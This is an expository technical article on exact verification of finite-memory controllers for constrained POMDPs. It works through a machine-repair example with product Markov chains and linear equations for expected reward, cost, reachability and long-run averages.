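# Exact verification of finite-memory controllers under cost limits, and comparable guarantees for learned agents

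## Agents with incomplete information, finite memory and cost limits

Exact verification of a finite-memory controller computes the average reward and average costs the controller will produce, before it goes into service. A controller is the part of an agent that turns what the agent perceives into actions. A designer can use the results to check whether the controller stays within a limit on, for example, defective parts or false alarms. The computation requires a complete probabilistic description of the environment and a controller whose memory has finitely many states. Learned agents usually meet neither condition. The underlying model comes from operations research, where machine maintenance was among the earliest applications.

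### A machine with an unreliable alarm

Take a machine that is either working or broken, in a housing that nobody can open during production. At each step an operator either runs it or repairs it. Some invented numbers, small enough for hand calculation:

| Action and state | Next state | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run, working | working 0.9, broken 0.1 | 1 | 0 |
| Run, broken | broken 1 | 0 | 1 |
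| Repair, either state | working 1 | 0 | 0 |

After each step, an alarm sounds with probability 0.8 if the machine is now broken and 0.2 if it works. The operator knows that the machine works at the start.

If the operator only ever runs the machine, its condition follows a Markov chain, which is a set of states with a probability for each move between them that depends only on the present state. A working machine breaks with probability 0.1 per step, and a broken one stays broken. A Markov decision process adds actions that alter these probabilities and a reward for each action in each state. If the agent cannot see the state and receives only observations, such as the alarm, the model is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Hauskrecht, 2000) formally defines a POMDP by its states, actions,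 observations, transition probabilities, observation probabilities and rewards. A policy specifies an action for every possible history of actions and observations.

The operator cannot see the machine's state but can compute the probability of each state given all past actions and observations. This probability distribution is the belief. After one step of running, before accounting for the alarm, the machine is broken with probability 0.1. The probability that it is broken and the alarm sounds is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, and the probability that it is working and the alarm sounds is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. If the alarm sounds, Bayes' rule puts the chance of a breakdown at 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.18), about 31 percent. A second alarm, after another step of running, raises it to about 71 percent, while silence at the first step would have lowered it to just under 3 percent. In the standard model, the belief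 contains everything in the history that matters for choosing well, so an operator who tracks it does not need to keep the history.

Rewards continue without end, so their sum can be infinite. To keep it finite, models usually use a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, multiplying each reward by γ once for every step that came before it. With γ = 0.9, the first reward counts in full, the second is multiplied by 0.9 and the third by 0.81, so a reward of 1 at every step adds up to 10. This discount factor can also be read as a 10 percent chance that the process ends after each step. The discounted total still depends on chance, including when the machine breaks and when the alarm misfires. Its average over all possible courses of events, weighted by their probabilities, is the expected discounted total. For rewards, this is called the value of the policy.

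### Controllers with finitely many nodes

A finite-state controller is a policy that can be drawn as a small diagram with finitely many nodes, one of which is the starting node. An action rule assigns an action to each node, and an update rule picks the next node from the current node and the latest observation. A simple controller for the machine has two nodes, Run and Repair, and starts in Run. From Run, an alarm leads to Repair and silence leads back to Run. From Repair, the next node is always Run. A controller that is slower to repair adds a third node, Alerted, between Run and Repair. The machine keeps running in Alerted, but another alarm leads to Repair, while silence leads back to Run. Neither controller stores a probability, and each remembers the past only through its current node.

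Definitions differ slightly in what determines the action. Hansen (1998), in *Solving POMDPs by Searching in Policy Space*, and Hauskrecht make it depend on the node alone. Chakraborty, Majumdar and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing POMDP Policies*, make it depend on both the node and the current observation, which is largely equivalent if nodes are added. The controller has one rule for choosing its action and another for choosing its next node, and either can be deterministic or random with set probabilities. Whether randomness helps depends on the goal. It does not help when the goal is to avoid bad states forever, so Chakraborty and colleagues leave it out.

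Such a coarse memory is easier to verify than the belief because a short list of nodes covers the controller's behaviour. Storing the whole history is infeasible, since two possible observations per step make more than a billion alarm sequences after thirty steps. Lusena, Li and colleagues (1999) rule out storing policies as tables for this reason in *My Brain is Full*. The belief has a fixed size, but it ranges over a continuum, as Kutay, Eryilmaz and Shroff (2026) stress in *Finite-Memory Control of POMDPs*. A computer can track a rounded belief, and many planners do, but such a policy can pass through endlessly many different beliefs, so no short list of situations covers its behaviour.

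Sometimes the best policy needs unlimited memory. Platzman (1979), in *New Concepts in Nonlinear Infinite-Horizon Stochastic Estimation and Control*, describes a game of guessing the state of a coin. On each turn the player either guesses or gathers information, and only the long-run share of correct guesses counts. An optimal strategy gathers information at steps 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, and guesses at all other steps. The information-gathering steps become so rare that the share of correct guesses tends to 1, but no finite memory can keep track for ever of whether the step number is a power of two. The example depends on its undiscounted criterion, because with a discount factor the player gathers information for a finite number of steps and then only guesses.

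Discounting does not remove the difficulty in general, since, as Hansen notes, some POMDPs have no optimal finite-state controller. What Hansen could prove is nearly as good in practice: a search that keeps improving a controller comes within any chosen distance of the optimum after finitely many rounds. (Allow infinitely many nodes and the format can represent any policy whatever, according to *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* (2026).)

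The loss from a memory that is too small can be substantial, and Kutay and colleagues worked out one case exactly. An object drifts around a ring of K positions, and the agent earns 1 at each step for naming the right one. With probability q the sensor reports the position outright; otherwise it reports only how far the object has just moved. An agent with unlimited memory never errs, because it can always add the movement to the last position. The best controller with B bits of memory, that is 2ᴮ nodes, loses

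γ(1 − q)/(1 − γ) × (1 − 2ᴮ/K)

in expected discounted reward, provided that 2ᴮ divides K. On a ring of eight positions, with q = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, two bits of memory cost the agent 2.25 out of a possible 10. Three bits cost it nothing, since eight nodes can hold eight positions.

A controller with finite memory can still retain a few key events indefinitely, as Yu and Bertsekas (2008) point out in *On Near Optimality of the Set of Finite-State Controllers for Average Cost*. If an inspection finds a crack, one node can stand for "cracked" for as long as the controller runs, whereas a policy that uses only the last ten observations no longer has access to that finding after ten steps. Yu and Bertsekas also proved that finite-state controllers can come arbitrarily close to the best long-run average cost, provided this best cost does not depend on how the system starts.

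### A limit on each cost

The table for the machine keeps reward and cost in separate columns. A designer could merge them by subtracting a penalty for every step of running a broken machine, but would then have to say how many good steps make up for a bad one. A constrained POMDP avoids that exchange rate. It has one reward to maximize and one or more costs, each with its own limit d:

maximize E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ]  subject to  E[ Σₜ γᵗ cᵢ(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ dᵢ for every cost i.

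Here sₜ and aₜ are the state and action at step t, r is the reward, cᵢ is the i-th cost, and E is the expected value. *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) states the problem in this form for a single cost, with rewards and costs between 0 and 1 per step. The limit then lies between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 for the machine. If the limit is 0.5, the expected discounted number of steps spent running a broken machine may not exceed 0.5. The quick controller loses production to repairs after false alarms. The patient one loses less but leaves a broken machine running longer, and its diagram alone does not show whether it exceeds the limit.

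Problems of this kind are common in engineering. Isom, Meyn and Braatz (2008), in *Piecewise Linear Dynamic Programming for Constrained POMDPs*, give the example of maintaining bridges and airframes, where inspections reveal damage only imperfectly. The operator wants to keep lifetime maintenance costs low while keeping the probability of failure below a limit such as one in a million. They also give the example of change detection, where a change must be detected quickly without too many false alarms. Their formulation minimizes one cost under a limit on another, and the limit must hold from every possible starting state, which is stricter than requiring it to hold from one known start.

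### Where the ideas came from

Platzman credits Drake (1962) and Åström (1965) with conceiving the POMDP independently. Smallwood and Sondik's classic *The Optimal Control of Partially Observable Markov Processes over a Finite Horizon* (1973) illustrates the model with machine maintenance. Lusena and colleagues trace the first finite-memory policies to Sondik's 1971 doctoral thesis. Platzman also studied finite-memory control in a thesis, *Finite memory estimation and control of finite probabilistic systems* (1977), and remarked in a 1979 paper that a system under a finite-memory controller is a Markov chain whose performance is easy to evaluate.

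The value of a fixed controller that starts in a given node is linear in the belief, an observation that Hauskrecht traces to a 1980 paper by Platzman. For example, if a controller earns 8 starting with a working machine and 6 starting with a broken one, it earns 7 on average when the two are equally likely. Evaluating the controller therefore requires only one number for each pair of state and node, rather than a calculation over the continuum of beliefs. These numbers solve a finite system of linear equations.

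In *Planning and Acting in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains*, Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1996) applied the operations-research techniques to planning in artificial intelligence. Hansen then developed an algorithm that searches over controllers directly. An earlier method by Sondik represented a policy by regions of belief space and had to convert it into a controller each time it computed the policy's value. According to Hansen, this conversion was so complicated that nobody used the method in practice. Hansen's algorithm represents the policy as a controller throughout, and alternates between evaluating the controller and improving it by changing, adding or removing nodes. On an aircraft-identification problem, it reached a first, coarse level of accuracy in 772 seconds, while the standard method of the time took 61,472 seconds.

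Isom and colleagues extended this to problems with limits by evaluating each controller twice, once for the objective and once for the constraint. Zhao and Swami, whom they cite, had already modelled radio spectrum sharing as a constrained POMDP in 2007, with a limit on the probability of colliding with a licensed user.

### Verification before deployment

Exact verification requires that the controller's nodes and both rules stay fixed in service, and it takes the model's probabilities as given. The controller and environment then form a Markov chain, the product chain, whose states are pairs of an environment state and a node. The quick controller has four such pairs. From "working, Run", the chain stays put with probability 0.72 and moves to "working, Repair" with probability 0.18 (a false alarm), to "broken, Repair" with 0.08, and to "broken, Run" with 0.02 (a breakdown that the alarm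 misses). Every possible run of the machine is a path through these four pairs, so a calculation on them covers all runs, including those too rare to turn up in testing.

In an example from Chakraborty and colleagues, a robot on a grid sees only the colour of its cell, and each move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise leaves it where it was. With probability 0.9³ = 0.729, a four-node controller brings the robot to a region where it can stay safe for ever. This figure is exact for this model. Checking a given controller in this way takes time polynomial in the sizes of the POMDP and the controller. *Constrained and Robust Policy Synthesis with Satisfiability-Modulo-Probabilistic-Model-Checking* (2025) restates the known results that finding a suitable controller is undecidable in general and NP-complete even for deterministic controllers of fixed size.

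An alternative is to simulate many runs and average the results. This yields a confidence interval, and at a confidence level of 95 percent, up to one such interval in twenty may miss the true value. Under a standard bound discussed in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2024), about 18,400 runs are enough to estimate any probability to within 0.01 at that level, and each further decimal place requires a hundred times as many. Rare failures are also hard to detect. If a bridge fails in one simulated lifetime out of a million, ten thousand simulated lifetimes will show no failure 99 times out of 100. Ruling out a failure rate above one in a million with 95 percent confidence takes about three million simulated lifetimes without a failure.

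Many simulation tools report intervals that fall short of their stated confidence, because they rely on the central limit theorem, which holds only approximately for a finite number of runs. Budde and colleagues checked the textbook interval for 50 runs at a nominal confidence of 90 percent and found that it fell below that level for many true probabilities. For simulation, they recommend statistical methods that do reach the stated confidence. A simulator needs very little memory, and in competitions that accept approximate answers it can easily outperform tools that explore every state. Those tools have to store the whole state space, which is impossible for many realistic models, but a product chain with four pairs is small enough to store.

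## Computing a controller's expected reward and cost from linear equations

For the machine with the unreliable alarm, the linear equations for a controller's expected reward and cost are few enough to solve by hand. In this version of the example, the alarm still sounds with probability 0.8 if the machine is broken, but only with probability 0.1, instead of 0.2, if it works. The controller now moves to Repair after any alarm, even one that sounds right after a repair, and to Run after any silence.

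As before, running a working machine earns a reward of 1, running a broken one incurs a cost of 1, and the discount factor is 0.9. The machine starts working, the controller starts in Run, and the designer accepts an expected discounted cost of at most 0.2.

### Building the product chain

Suppose that the machine works and the controller is in Run. The controller runs the machine, which still works after the step with probability 0.9 and breaks with probability 0.1. Then the alarm sounds or stays silent, and this settles the next node. Multiplying along the branches gives the probability of each next pair:

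- still working, silence: 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, next pair (working, Run)
- still working, false alarm: 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, next pair (working, Repair)
- broken, alarm: 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, next pair (broken, Repair)
- broken, silence: 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, next pair (broken, Run)

A broken machine in Run stays broken, so only the alarm matters, and it catches the breakdown with probability 0.8. After a repair the machine works, whatever its condition was before. The controller then returns to Run with probability 0.9 or starts a needless second repair with probability 0.1. These numbers fill a table with one row for each present pair and one column for each next pair:

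| From | to (working, Run) | to (broken, Run) | to (working, Repair) | to (broken, Repair) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (working, Run) | 0.81 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| (broken, Run) | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 |
| (working, Repair) | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| (broken, Repair) | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |

The table is the transition matrix P of the product chain. Meuleau, Kim and colleagues (2013), in *Solving POMDPs by Searching the Space of Finite Policies*, give the general formula:

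P((s, n), (s′, n′)) = Σₐ ψ(a | n) · T(s′ | s, a) · Σₒ O(o | s′) · η(n′ | n, o)

Here ψ(a | n) is the probability that the controller chooses action a in node n, and T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that this action takes the environment from state s to state s′. O(o | s′) is the probability of observation o in state s′, and η(n′ | n, o) is the probability that the controller then moves from node n to node n′. For a deterministic controller, the values of ψ and η are always 0 or 1.

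The pair of machine condition and controller node forms a Markov chain because it contains everything that affects the next pair. The machine's condition alone is not a Markov chain, because a broken machine stays broken in Run and recovers in Repair. The sequence of nodes is not one either, because the chance of an alarm depends on the machine's hidden condition. The operator never sees this condition, but only the analyst uses the product chain, and the analyst has the model and can average over everything hidden from the operator.

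Timing conventions vary, and they affect the numbers. In Ahmadi, Sharan and Burdick (2020), *Stochastic Finite State Control of POMDPs with LTL Specifications*, the controller receives an observation, then draws its action and next node together. The pairs still form a Markov chain, but the formula for P changes, and the starting distribution μ can change too. In the machine example, μ puts all its weight on (working, Run). If the operator heard the alarm once before the first action, a false alarm would send the controller to Repair one time in ten, so μ would put 0.9 on (working, Run) and 0.1 on (working, Repair).

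In verification, every entry of P is a number. If a designer leaves some of the controller's probabilities open, the entries become formulas in these unknowns. Junges, Jansen and colleagues (2017) show in *Permissive Finite-State Controllers of POMDPs using Parameter Synthesis* that designing a randomized controller for a POMDP is equivalent to choosing values for the unknowns in such a chain.

### Backward equations: the value of each pair

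Let V(x) be the expected discounted total of some reward or cost if the chain starts in pair x. This total consists of what the first step brings, c(x), and of everything later, which is worth V(x′) if the chain moves to x′ but counts only γ times as much because it starts one step later. Averaging over the possible next pairs gives

V(x) = c(x) + γ Σ P(x, x′) V(x′), or in matrix form V = c + γPV.

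These are the backward equations, in which each value depends on the values one step later. Hansen uses them for deterministic controllers, with one equation for each pair of node and state. If the controller chooses among its actions at random, c(x) is the average over these actions.

Number the pairs in the order of the table, from 1 for (working, Run) to 4 for (broken, Repair). Only pair 1 earns a reward, so the equations for the reward are

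V₁ = 1 + 0.9 (0.81 V₁ + 0.02 V₂ + 0.09 V₃ + 0.08 V₄)
V₂ = 0.9 (0.2 V₂ + 0.8 V₄)
V₃ = 0.9 (0.9 V₁ + 0.1 V₃)
V₄ = 0.9 (0.9 V₁ + 0.1 V₃)

The last two equations have identical right-hand sides, so V₃ = V₄. Once a repair is under way, its value doesn't depend on whether the machine needed it. The third equation then simplifies to 0.91 V₃ = 0.81 V₁, so V₃ = 0.890110 V₁. The second simplifies to 0.82 V₂ = 0.72 V₄, so V₂ = 0.781560 V₁. Substituting these into the first equation gives V₁ = 1 + 0.879255 V₁, so V₁ = 1 / 0.120745 = 8.282.

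For the cost, the constant 1 appears in the second equation instead of the first, because only (broken, Run) has a nonzero cost. The other coefficients stay the same. The second equation gives V₂ = 1.219512 + 0.781560 V₁, and the first becomes V₁ = 0.021951 + 0.879255 V₁, so V₁ = 0.182, which is within the controller's limit of 0.2.

| Starting pair | Expected reward | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
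| (working, Run) | 8.282 | 0.182 |
| (broken, Run) | 6.473 | 1.362 |
| (working or broken, Repair) | 7.372 | 0.162 |

The probabilities in the model are all fractions, so elimination can use fractions too, without rounding. The reward is 7462/901 and the cost is 819/4505. The cost limit of 0.2 equals 901/4505, so the cost is definitely below it.

The backward form gives the result for every starting pair. If the controller starts by running a broken machine, its expected cost is 1.362, almost seven times the limit. The expected cost of 0.182 assumes that the machine works at the start. If the machine is instead broken at the start with probability p, the expected cost is 0.182 (1 − p) + 1.362 p, which stays within the limit only while p is below about 1.5 percent.

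### Forward equations: the time spent in each pair

One can also follow the probabilities forward from the start. The chain starts in (working, Run). After one step, its probabilities are those in the first row of the table, with 0.02 on (broken, Run). After two steps, the probability of (broken, Run) is 0.0202. With the discount, these two steps contribute 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.018 and 0.81 × 0.0202 ≈ 0.016 to the expected discounted time spent running a broken machine. The sum of these contributions over all steps is the pair's occupancy, the expected discounted number of steps the chain spends in that pair.

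No infinite sum is necessary, because the occupancies satisfy linear equations of their own. The chain is in pair x′ either because it started there or because it came from some pair x one step earlier, so

y(x′) = μ(x′) + γ Σ P(x, x′) y(x), or y = μ + γPᵀy.

The sum now runs over the pairs from which the chain can arrive, down a column of the table instead of along a row, hence the transposed matrix Pᵀ. For the machine, this gives

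y₁ = 1 + 0.9 (0.81 y₁ + 0.9 y₃ + 0.9 y₄)
y₂ = 0.9 (0.02 y₁ + 0.2 y₂)
y₃ = 0.9 (0.09 y₁ + 0.1 y₃ + 0.1 y₄)
y₄ = 0.9 (0.08 y₁ + 0.8 y₂)

From the second equation, y₂ = 0.021951 y₁. The fourth then gives y₄ = 0.087805 y₁, and the third gives y₃ = 0.097695 y₁. Adding all four equations gives a shortcut for the last unknown. Each row of P sums to 1, so the total Y of the occupancies satisfies Y = 1 + 0.9 Y, which makes it 10. Hence 1.207451 y₁ = 10, and the occupancies are

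| Pair | Occupancy |
|---|---|
| (working, Run) | 8.282 |
| (broken, Run) | 0.182 |
| (working, Repair) | 0.809 |
| (broken, Repair) | 0.727 |

Multiplying each occupancy by the reward of its pair and adding up gives 8.282 × 1 = 8.282, and the same with the cost gives 0.182 × 1 = 0.182, as before. The agreement holds for every chain, and the proof takes two lines. Multiply the forward equations by V and the backward equations by y:

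yᵀV = μᵀV + γ yᵀPV
yᵀV = yᵀc + γ yᵀPV

The last terms are equal, so μᵀV = yᵀc. The left side is the value averaged over the starting distribution, and the right side is the cost per step weighted by the time spent in each pair.

The occupancies also show that more than half of the controller's repairs, 0.809 out of 1.536 discounted steps, go to a machine that already works. If the designer later counts spare parts, at two units per repair, the expected discounted consumption is 2 × 1.536 = 3.07 units, with no new equations to solve. The forward form therefore suits problems with several limits. *Approximate Linear Programming for Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Poupart, Malhotra and colleagues, 2015) uses it to compute the exact reward and costs of its controllers. The backward form suits a controller that must perform well from several starts.

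Moving the unknowns to the left side in both forms gives (I − γP) V = c and (I − γPᵀ) y = μ, where I is the identity matrix. The matrix I − γP depends on the environment, the controller and the discount factor. It contains no rewards, costs or limits, so a computer can factor it once and reuse the factors for the reward and every cost with the same discount factor. A cost with a different discount factor needs a separate factorization because changing γ changes the matrix.

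We can use the same calculation to answer the question about the quick and patient controllers in the opening example, where the alarm sounds falsely with probability 0.2 and the limit is 0.5. The patient controller uses its extra node to wait for a second alarm, and its chain has six pairs.

| Controller | Equations | Expected reward | Expected cost | Limit of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | 4 | 7.863 | 0.173 | met |
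| Patient | 6 | 8.106 | 1.091 | exceeded |

Waiting for confirmation raises the reward by about 3 percent and multiplies the cost by six. Both figures would be hard to guess from the diagrams.

### Why there is exactly one solution

A verdict based on these equations is reliable only if they have a single solution, and a discount factor γ below 1 ensures this. Suppose that V and W both solve the backward equations. Subtracting one set from the other removes c and leaves V − W = γP(V − W). Let d be the largest absolute difference between V and W over all pairs. Each entry of P(V − W) is a weighted average of the entries of V − W, so its absolute value is at most d. Therefore d ≤ γd. Since γ is less than 1, d must be 0, so V and W are equal.

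A linear system with as many equations as unknowns has a solution whenever it cannot have two, so V exists and is unique. Transposing a square matrix preserves this property, so the forward equations also have exactly one solution. The argument requires only that P's entries are nonnegative and its rows sum to 1, which is true of every product chain regardless of how well the controller performs.

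Because the gap shrinks, we can also compute the solution by starting with V = 0 and repeatedly replacing V with c + γPV. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ. Hauskrecht uses the same contraction property for optimal values, where a maximum over actions makes the equations nonlinear. For the machine, the initial error is at most 10, and 88 rounds bring it below 0.001. With a discount factor of 0.99 and the same reward per step, the initial error can be as large as 100, and the same accuracy takes up to 1,146 rounds.

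### Totals and probabilities without a discount

Discounting suits some requirements poorly. For instance, a limit on the probability of an accident should count late and early accidents equally. Setting γ to 1 removes the discount, but the argument for uniqueness then gives only d ≤ d, which does not prove that the solution is unique.

Without a discount, the expected total cost can be infinite if the chain keeps returning to the same pairs. A state of a Markov chain is recurrent if the chain is certain to return after visiting it, and transient if there is some chance that it never does. Mertens, Katoen and colleagues (2024), in *Accurately Computing Expected Visiting Times and Stationary Distributions in Markov Chains*, use the forward equations with γ = 1 only for the transient states, where the expected number of visits is finite and the equations have exactly one solution. A recurrent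 state that the chain can reach has an infinite expected number of visits. In the machine example, all four pairs are recurrent, so the undiscounted cost is infinite and no finite values solve the backward equations.

Suppose instead that the operator shuts the machine down permanently at the first alarm. From (working, Run), the chain stays put with probability 0.81, moves to (broken, Run) with probability 0.02, and moves to a new state, Off, with probability 0.17. From (broken, Run), it stays put with probability 0.2 and otherwise moves to Off. Both Run pairs are now transient. The expected number of productive steps, y₁, satisfies y₁ = 1 + 0.81 y₁, which gives 5.26. The expected number of steps spent running a broken machine, y₂, satisfies y₂ = 0.02 y₁ + 0.2 y₂, which gives 0.132.

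A related quantity is the probability x that the operator ever runs a broken machine. This is a reachability probability, the chance that a chain ever enters a target set, here the pair (broken, Run). If z is the corresponding probability from Off, the equations are

x = 0.81 x + 0.02 + 0.17 z
z = z

The second equation is true for every z. If z = 0, then x = 0.02 / 0.19 = 0.105. If z = 0.5, then x = 0.553, and if z = 1, then x = 1. All three solutions satisfy the equations, but only the first is right, because a machine that is off never runs. A program that solves the equations by repeated substitution can settle on a wrong solution. If it starts with all unknowns at 1, it stays there and returns a failure probability of 1, when the true probability is about 0.1.

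The probabilities of reaching the target are the smallest solution without negative entries, and repeated substitution from 0 converges to it. A direct solver first needs the probabilities set to 0 for all states with no path to the target. A backward search from the target through the chain's diagram finds these states. *A Direct Reduction from Stochastic Parity Games to Simple Stochastic Games* (2025) states that the equations then have exactly one solution for the remaining states outside the target. Each of these remaining states has a path to the target, so over enough steps some probability always leaves the set, which guarantees a unique solution just as a discount factor would.

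The equations for expected totals can also have more than one solution. If Off has no cost, for example, its equation is V = V, which any number solves. *Compositional Probabilistic Model Checking with String Diagrams of MDPs* (2023) therefore uses the least solution for both probabilities and rewards, and obtains it by first removing positions that cannot affect the result.

The probability of running a broken machine at least once, 0.105, is lower than the expected number of such steps, 0.132, because a missed breakdown sometimes leads to several such steps. To express the probability as an expected cost, a designer can assign a cost of 1 to entering (broken, Run) and end the process there, so that the cost is counted at most once. A limit on the probability of failure then takes the same form as any other cost limit.

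A single forward solution can give many probabilities. Mertens and colleagues demonstrate this with the Fast Dice Roller, a program that simulates a fair die with coin flips. The usual check solves a separate system of equations for each face of the die, but solving for the expected number of visits to each state takes only one system. For a six-sided die, each state just before the outcome has 1/3 expected visits, and the final coin flip halves this to give each face a probability of 1/6.

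### Long-run averages

The operator of a long-running plant may care more about the share of time its machines run broken than about any total. For the original controller, which repairs, we can compute this share by following the chain from one arrival at (working, Run) to the next. Each cycle contains exactly one step in (working, Run). The expected number of steps in (broken, Run) solves u = 0.02 + 0.2 u, which gives 0.025. The expected numbers for (broken, Repair) and (working, Repair) are 0.1 and 0.111, by the same reasoning. An average cycle therefore lasts 1.236 steps, so the machine runs broken in 0.025 / 1.236, or 2.0 percent, of all steps and is productive in 1 / 1.236, or 80.9 percent.

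Mertens and colleagues use this method in general. They redirect every transition into one chosen state to a new final state, compute the expected number of visits to each state before the chain reaches the final state, and divide each number by their sum. This turns a question about infinite time into one about transient states, for which the equations have a unique solution.

Discounted results are on a different scale from long-run averages, but dividing them by the total occupancy makes them comparable. With γ = 0.9, the machine spends 0.182 out of 10 discounted steps running broken, or 1.8 percent. This is slightly below the long-run 2.0 percent because the machine starts in working order and discounting gives extra weight to early steps. With γ = 0.99, the starting condition matters less, and the relative difference between the two figures is only about one percent.

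In the machine example, the long-run share does not depend on the starting pair because the chain can reach every pair from every other. Under other controllers, the chain may have several recurrent classes, which are groups of recurrent states that it never leaves after entering. Each class has its own long-run average, and the overall average weights each class by the probability of ending up in it. This average may not match any single run. For example, if a robot is equally likely to settle in a region where it wastes no time or in one where it wastes 4 percent, the expected share of wasted time is 2 percent.

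### Rules about the order of events

A cost that depends only on the current state and action cannot express requirements about the order of events, such as the rule that a broken machine must never run for two steps in a row. The expected cost of 0.182 does not determine how often the controller violates this rule, since the same total could come from many isolated steps or from a few long stretches.

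The standard solution is to add a finite automaton to the product. A finite automaton has finitely many states, reads events one at a time and updates its state after each one. Three states are enough for this rule: "clear", "one broken run just now" and "violated". The automaton advances by one state when it reads (broken, Run) and returns to "clear" when it reads any other pair, except that it never leaves "violated". Each state of the product chain is now a triple of environment state, node and automaton state, so checking the rule about order becomes a reachability problem, which is to compute the probability that the chain enters a triple with "violated".

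If the process ends with probability 0.1 after each step, the probability is 2.6 percent. The calculation again needs one equation per triple, though the equations for unreachable triples can be omitted. If the process never ends, the probability is 1, since the chain keeps returning to (broken, Run) and has a one in five chance of staying there each time.

*Optimal Control of Logically Constrained Partially Observable and Multi-Agent Markov Decision Processes* (Kalagarla, Kartik and colleagues, 2023) expresses such rules in a general form using linear temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic. Its examples for a warehouse robot include always avoiding hazardous areas and always eventually reaching a charging station after the battery runs low. For runs of finite length, each formula has a corresponding automaton. Giving a reward of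 1 when a run ends in an accepting state makes the expected reward equal to the probability of obeying the rule. The designer can then add a minimum for this probability to the cost constraints.

Kalagarla and colleagues also interpret the discount factor as setting the chance of stopping after each step. This lets a designer combine a rule that applies to the whole run with a discounted reward, if the random stopping time is a sensible model of how long the job lasts.

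The automaton is used only in the analysis, so the agent does not need to carry it. The automaton reads the true state, including the machine's hidden condition, while the controller receives the same observations as before. A controller whose actions depend on task progress must track that progress in its nodes, using its observations, and its estimate may be wrong. The product chain includes these errors with their correct probabilities.

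Rules for runs that never end need a different acceptance criterion, because there is no final state to inspect. Ahmadi and colleagues use a Rabin automaton, which has pairs of sets called Avoid and Repeat. It accepts a run if, for at least one pair, the run enters Avoid only finitely often and Repeat infinitely often. In a finite chain, only the recurrent classes matter, since states outside them are visited finitely often. The probability of satisfying the rule is therefore the probability of entering a recurrent class that, for some pair, contains a Repeat state and no Avoid state. The machine with the repairing controller satisfies "repairs never cease" with probability 1. It satisfies "from some time on, a broken machine never runs" with probability 0, because its only recurrent class includes (broken, Run).

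### The size of the system and the cost of solving it

An environment with |S| states and a controller with |N| nodes give |S| × |N| equations, and an automaton with |Q| states multiplies this number by |Q|. According to Ahmadi and colleagues, translating a formula into a Rabin automaton can make |Q| doubly exponential in the formula's length in the worst case, though the translation takes only polynomial time for some useful classes of formulas.

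Solving n equations by ordinary elimination takes about ⅔n³ arithmetic operations. An environment with 100 states and a controller with 10 nodes give n = 1,000, or about 670 million operations, which a laptop completes in well under a second. Computing each additional expected cost takes about 2n² operations, or two million, because it reuses the factored matrix. By contrast, Hansen's update step for improving a controller takes exponential time in the worst case.

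For larger systems, the number of zeros in P matters more than its size. Most environments can move from a state to only a few others in one step. Meuleau and colleagues point out that if a state has K successors on average, the work for one round of repeated substitution grows with |N|² × K × |S| instead of |N|² × |S|². The controllers are often sparse as well. One test problem in Hansen (2012), *Sparse Stochastic Finite-State Controllers for POMDPs*, is a robot in a hallway with 60 states, 5 actions and 21 observations. Each node of a 300-node controller for this problem has 31,505 parameters, of which only about 100 on average are nonzero. The product chain has 18,000 pairs, so a full matrix for it would have 324 million entries, most of them zero.

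Such methods can solve systems with millions of equations. Mertens and colleagues verified a Fast Dice Roller for 32,000 faces, a chain with 4,800,255 states, within a 30-minute time limit on four processor cores. On this model, exact arithmetic with fractions took about as long as an iterative method with guaranteed error bounds, but it was much slower on a broader set of benchmarks.

The linear system usually becomes too large because of the environment states, whose number can grow exponentially with the number of parts in the model. Designers choose the number of controller nodes and usually keep it small. A plant with twenty machines, each working or broken, has 2²⁰ (about a million) states, so a controller with ten nodes gives more than ten million equations. Adding ten more machines multiplies that number by about a thousand.

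## What a limit on expected cost promises, and how controllers that meet it are found

A limit on expected cost restricts only the average over all possible runs, so a single run can cost far more. Suppose a controller incurs a cost of 20 in one run out of a hundred and no cost in the others. Its expected cost is 0.01 × 20 = 0.2, so it meets a limit of 0.2, just like a controller that costs 0.2 every time.

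The repairing controller of the previous section meets the same limit, with an expected discounted cost of 0.182. But its product chain keeps returning to the pair (broken, Run), so the machine is certain to run while broken at some time. The discounted cost of a single execution also often exceeds 0.2. Running while broken at any one of the first sixteen steps is enough, because that step adds at least 0.9¹⁵, or about 0.206, to the cost. The chance of this happening is about 23 percent.

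A limit on expected cost still gives some protection against runs with a high total cost. If costs are never negative, the chance of a total of k or more is at most the expected cost divided by k (Markov's inequality). With an expected cost of 0.2, the chance is at most 20 percent for a total of 1 or more, and at most 1 percent for a total of 20 or more. The controller with the rare cost of 20 has exactly that 1 percent chance.

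Poupart and colleagues advise against limiting the actual cost of every run. Such a limit requires the probability of exceeding it to be exactly zero, and designers can rarely rule out a robot crash or a system failure. Often no policy would meet the limit, or the only ones that did would be too cautious to perform well.

### Failure probabilities and the most expensive runs

As in the previous section, a limit on the probability of failure becomes an undiscounted cost limit if a failure costs 1 and ends the run. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) lists falls, deaths in intensive care, bankruptcies and blackouts as failures that fit this form. In the machine example, the probability of ever running the machine while it is broken is 13.4 percent if each step has a 10 percent chance of being the last.

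Discounting would make late failures count for very little. With a discount factor of 0.9, a failure certain to occur at step 50 would add only 0.005 to the expected cost. Walraven and Spaan (2018), in *Column Generation Algorithms for Constrained POMDPs*, object to discounting resources for a similar reason. A repair budget is a sum of money, and "discounted money spent" has no clear meaning for the people who must keep to it. They therefore use a fixed number of steps and no discount.

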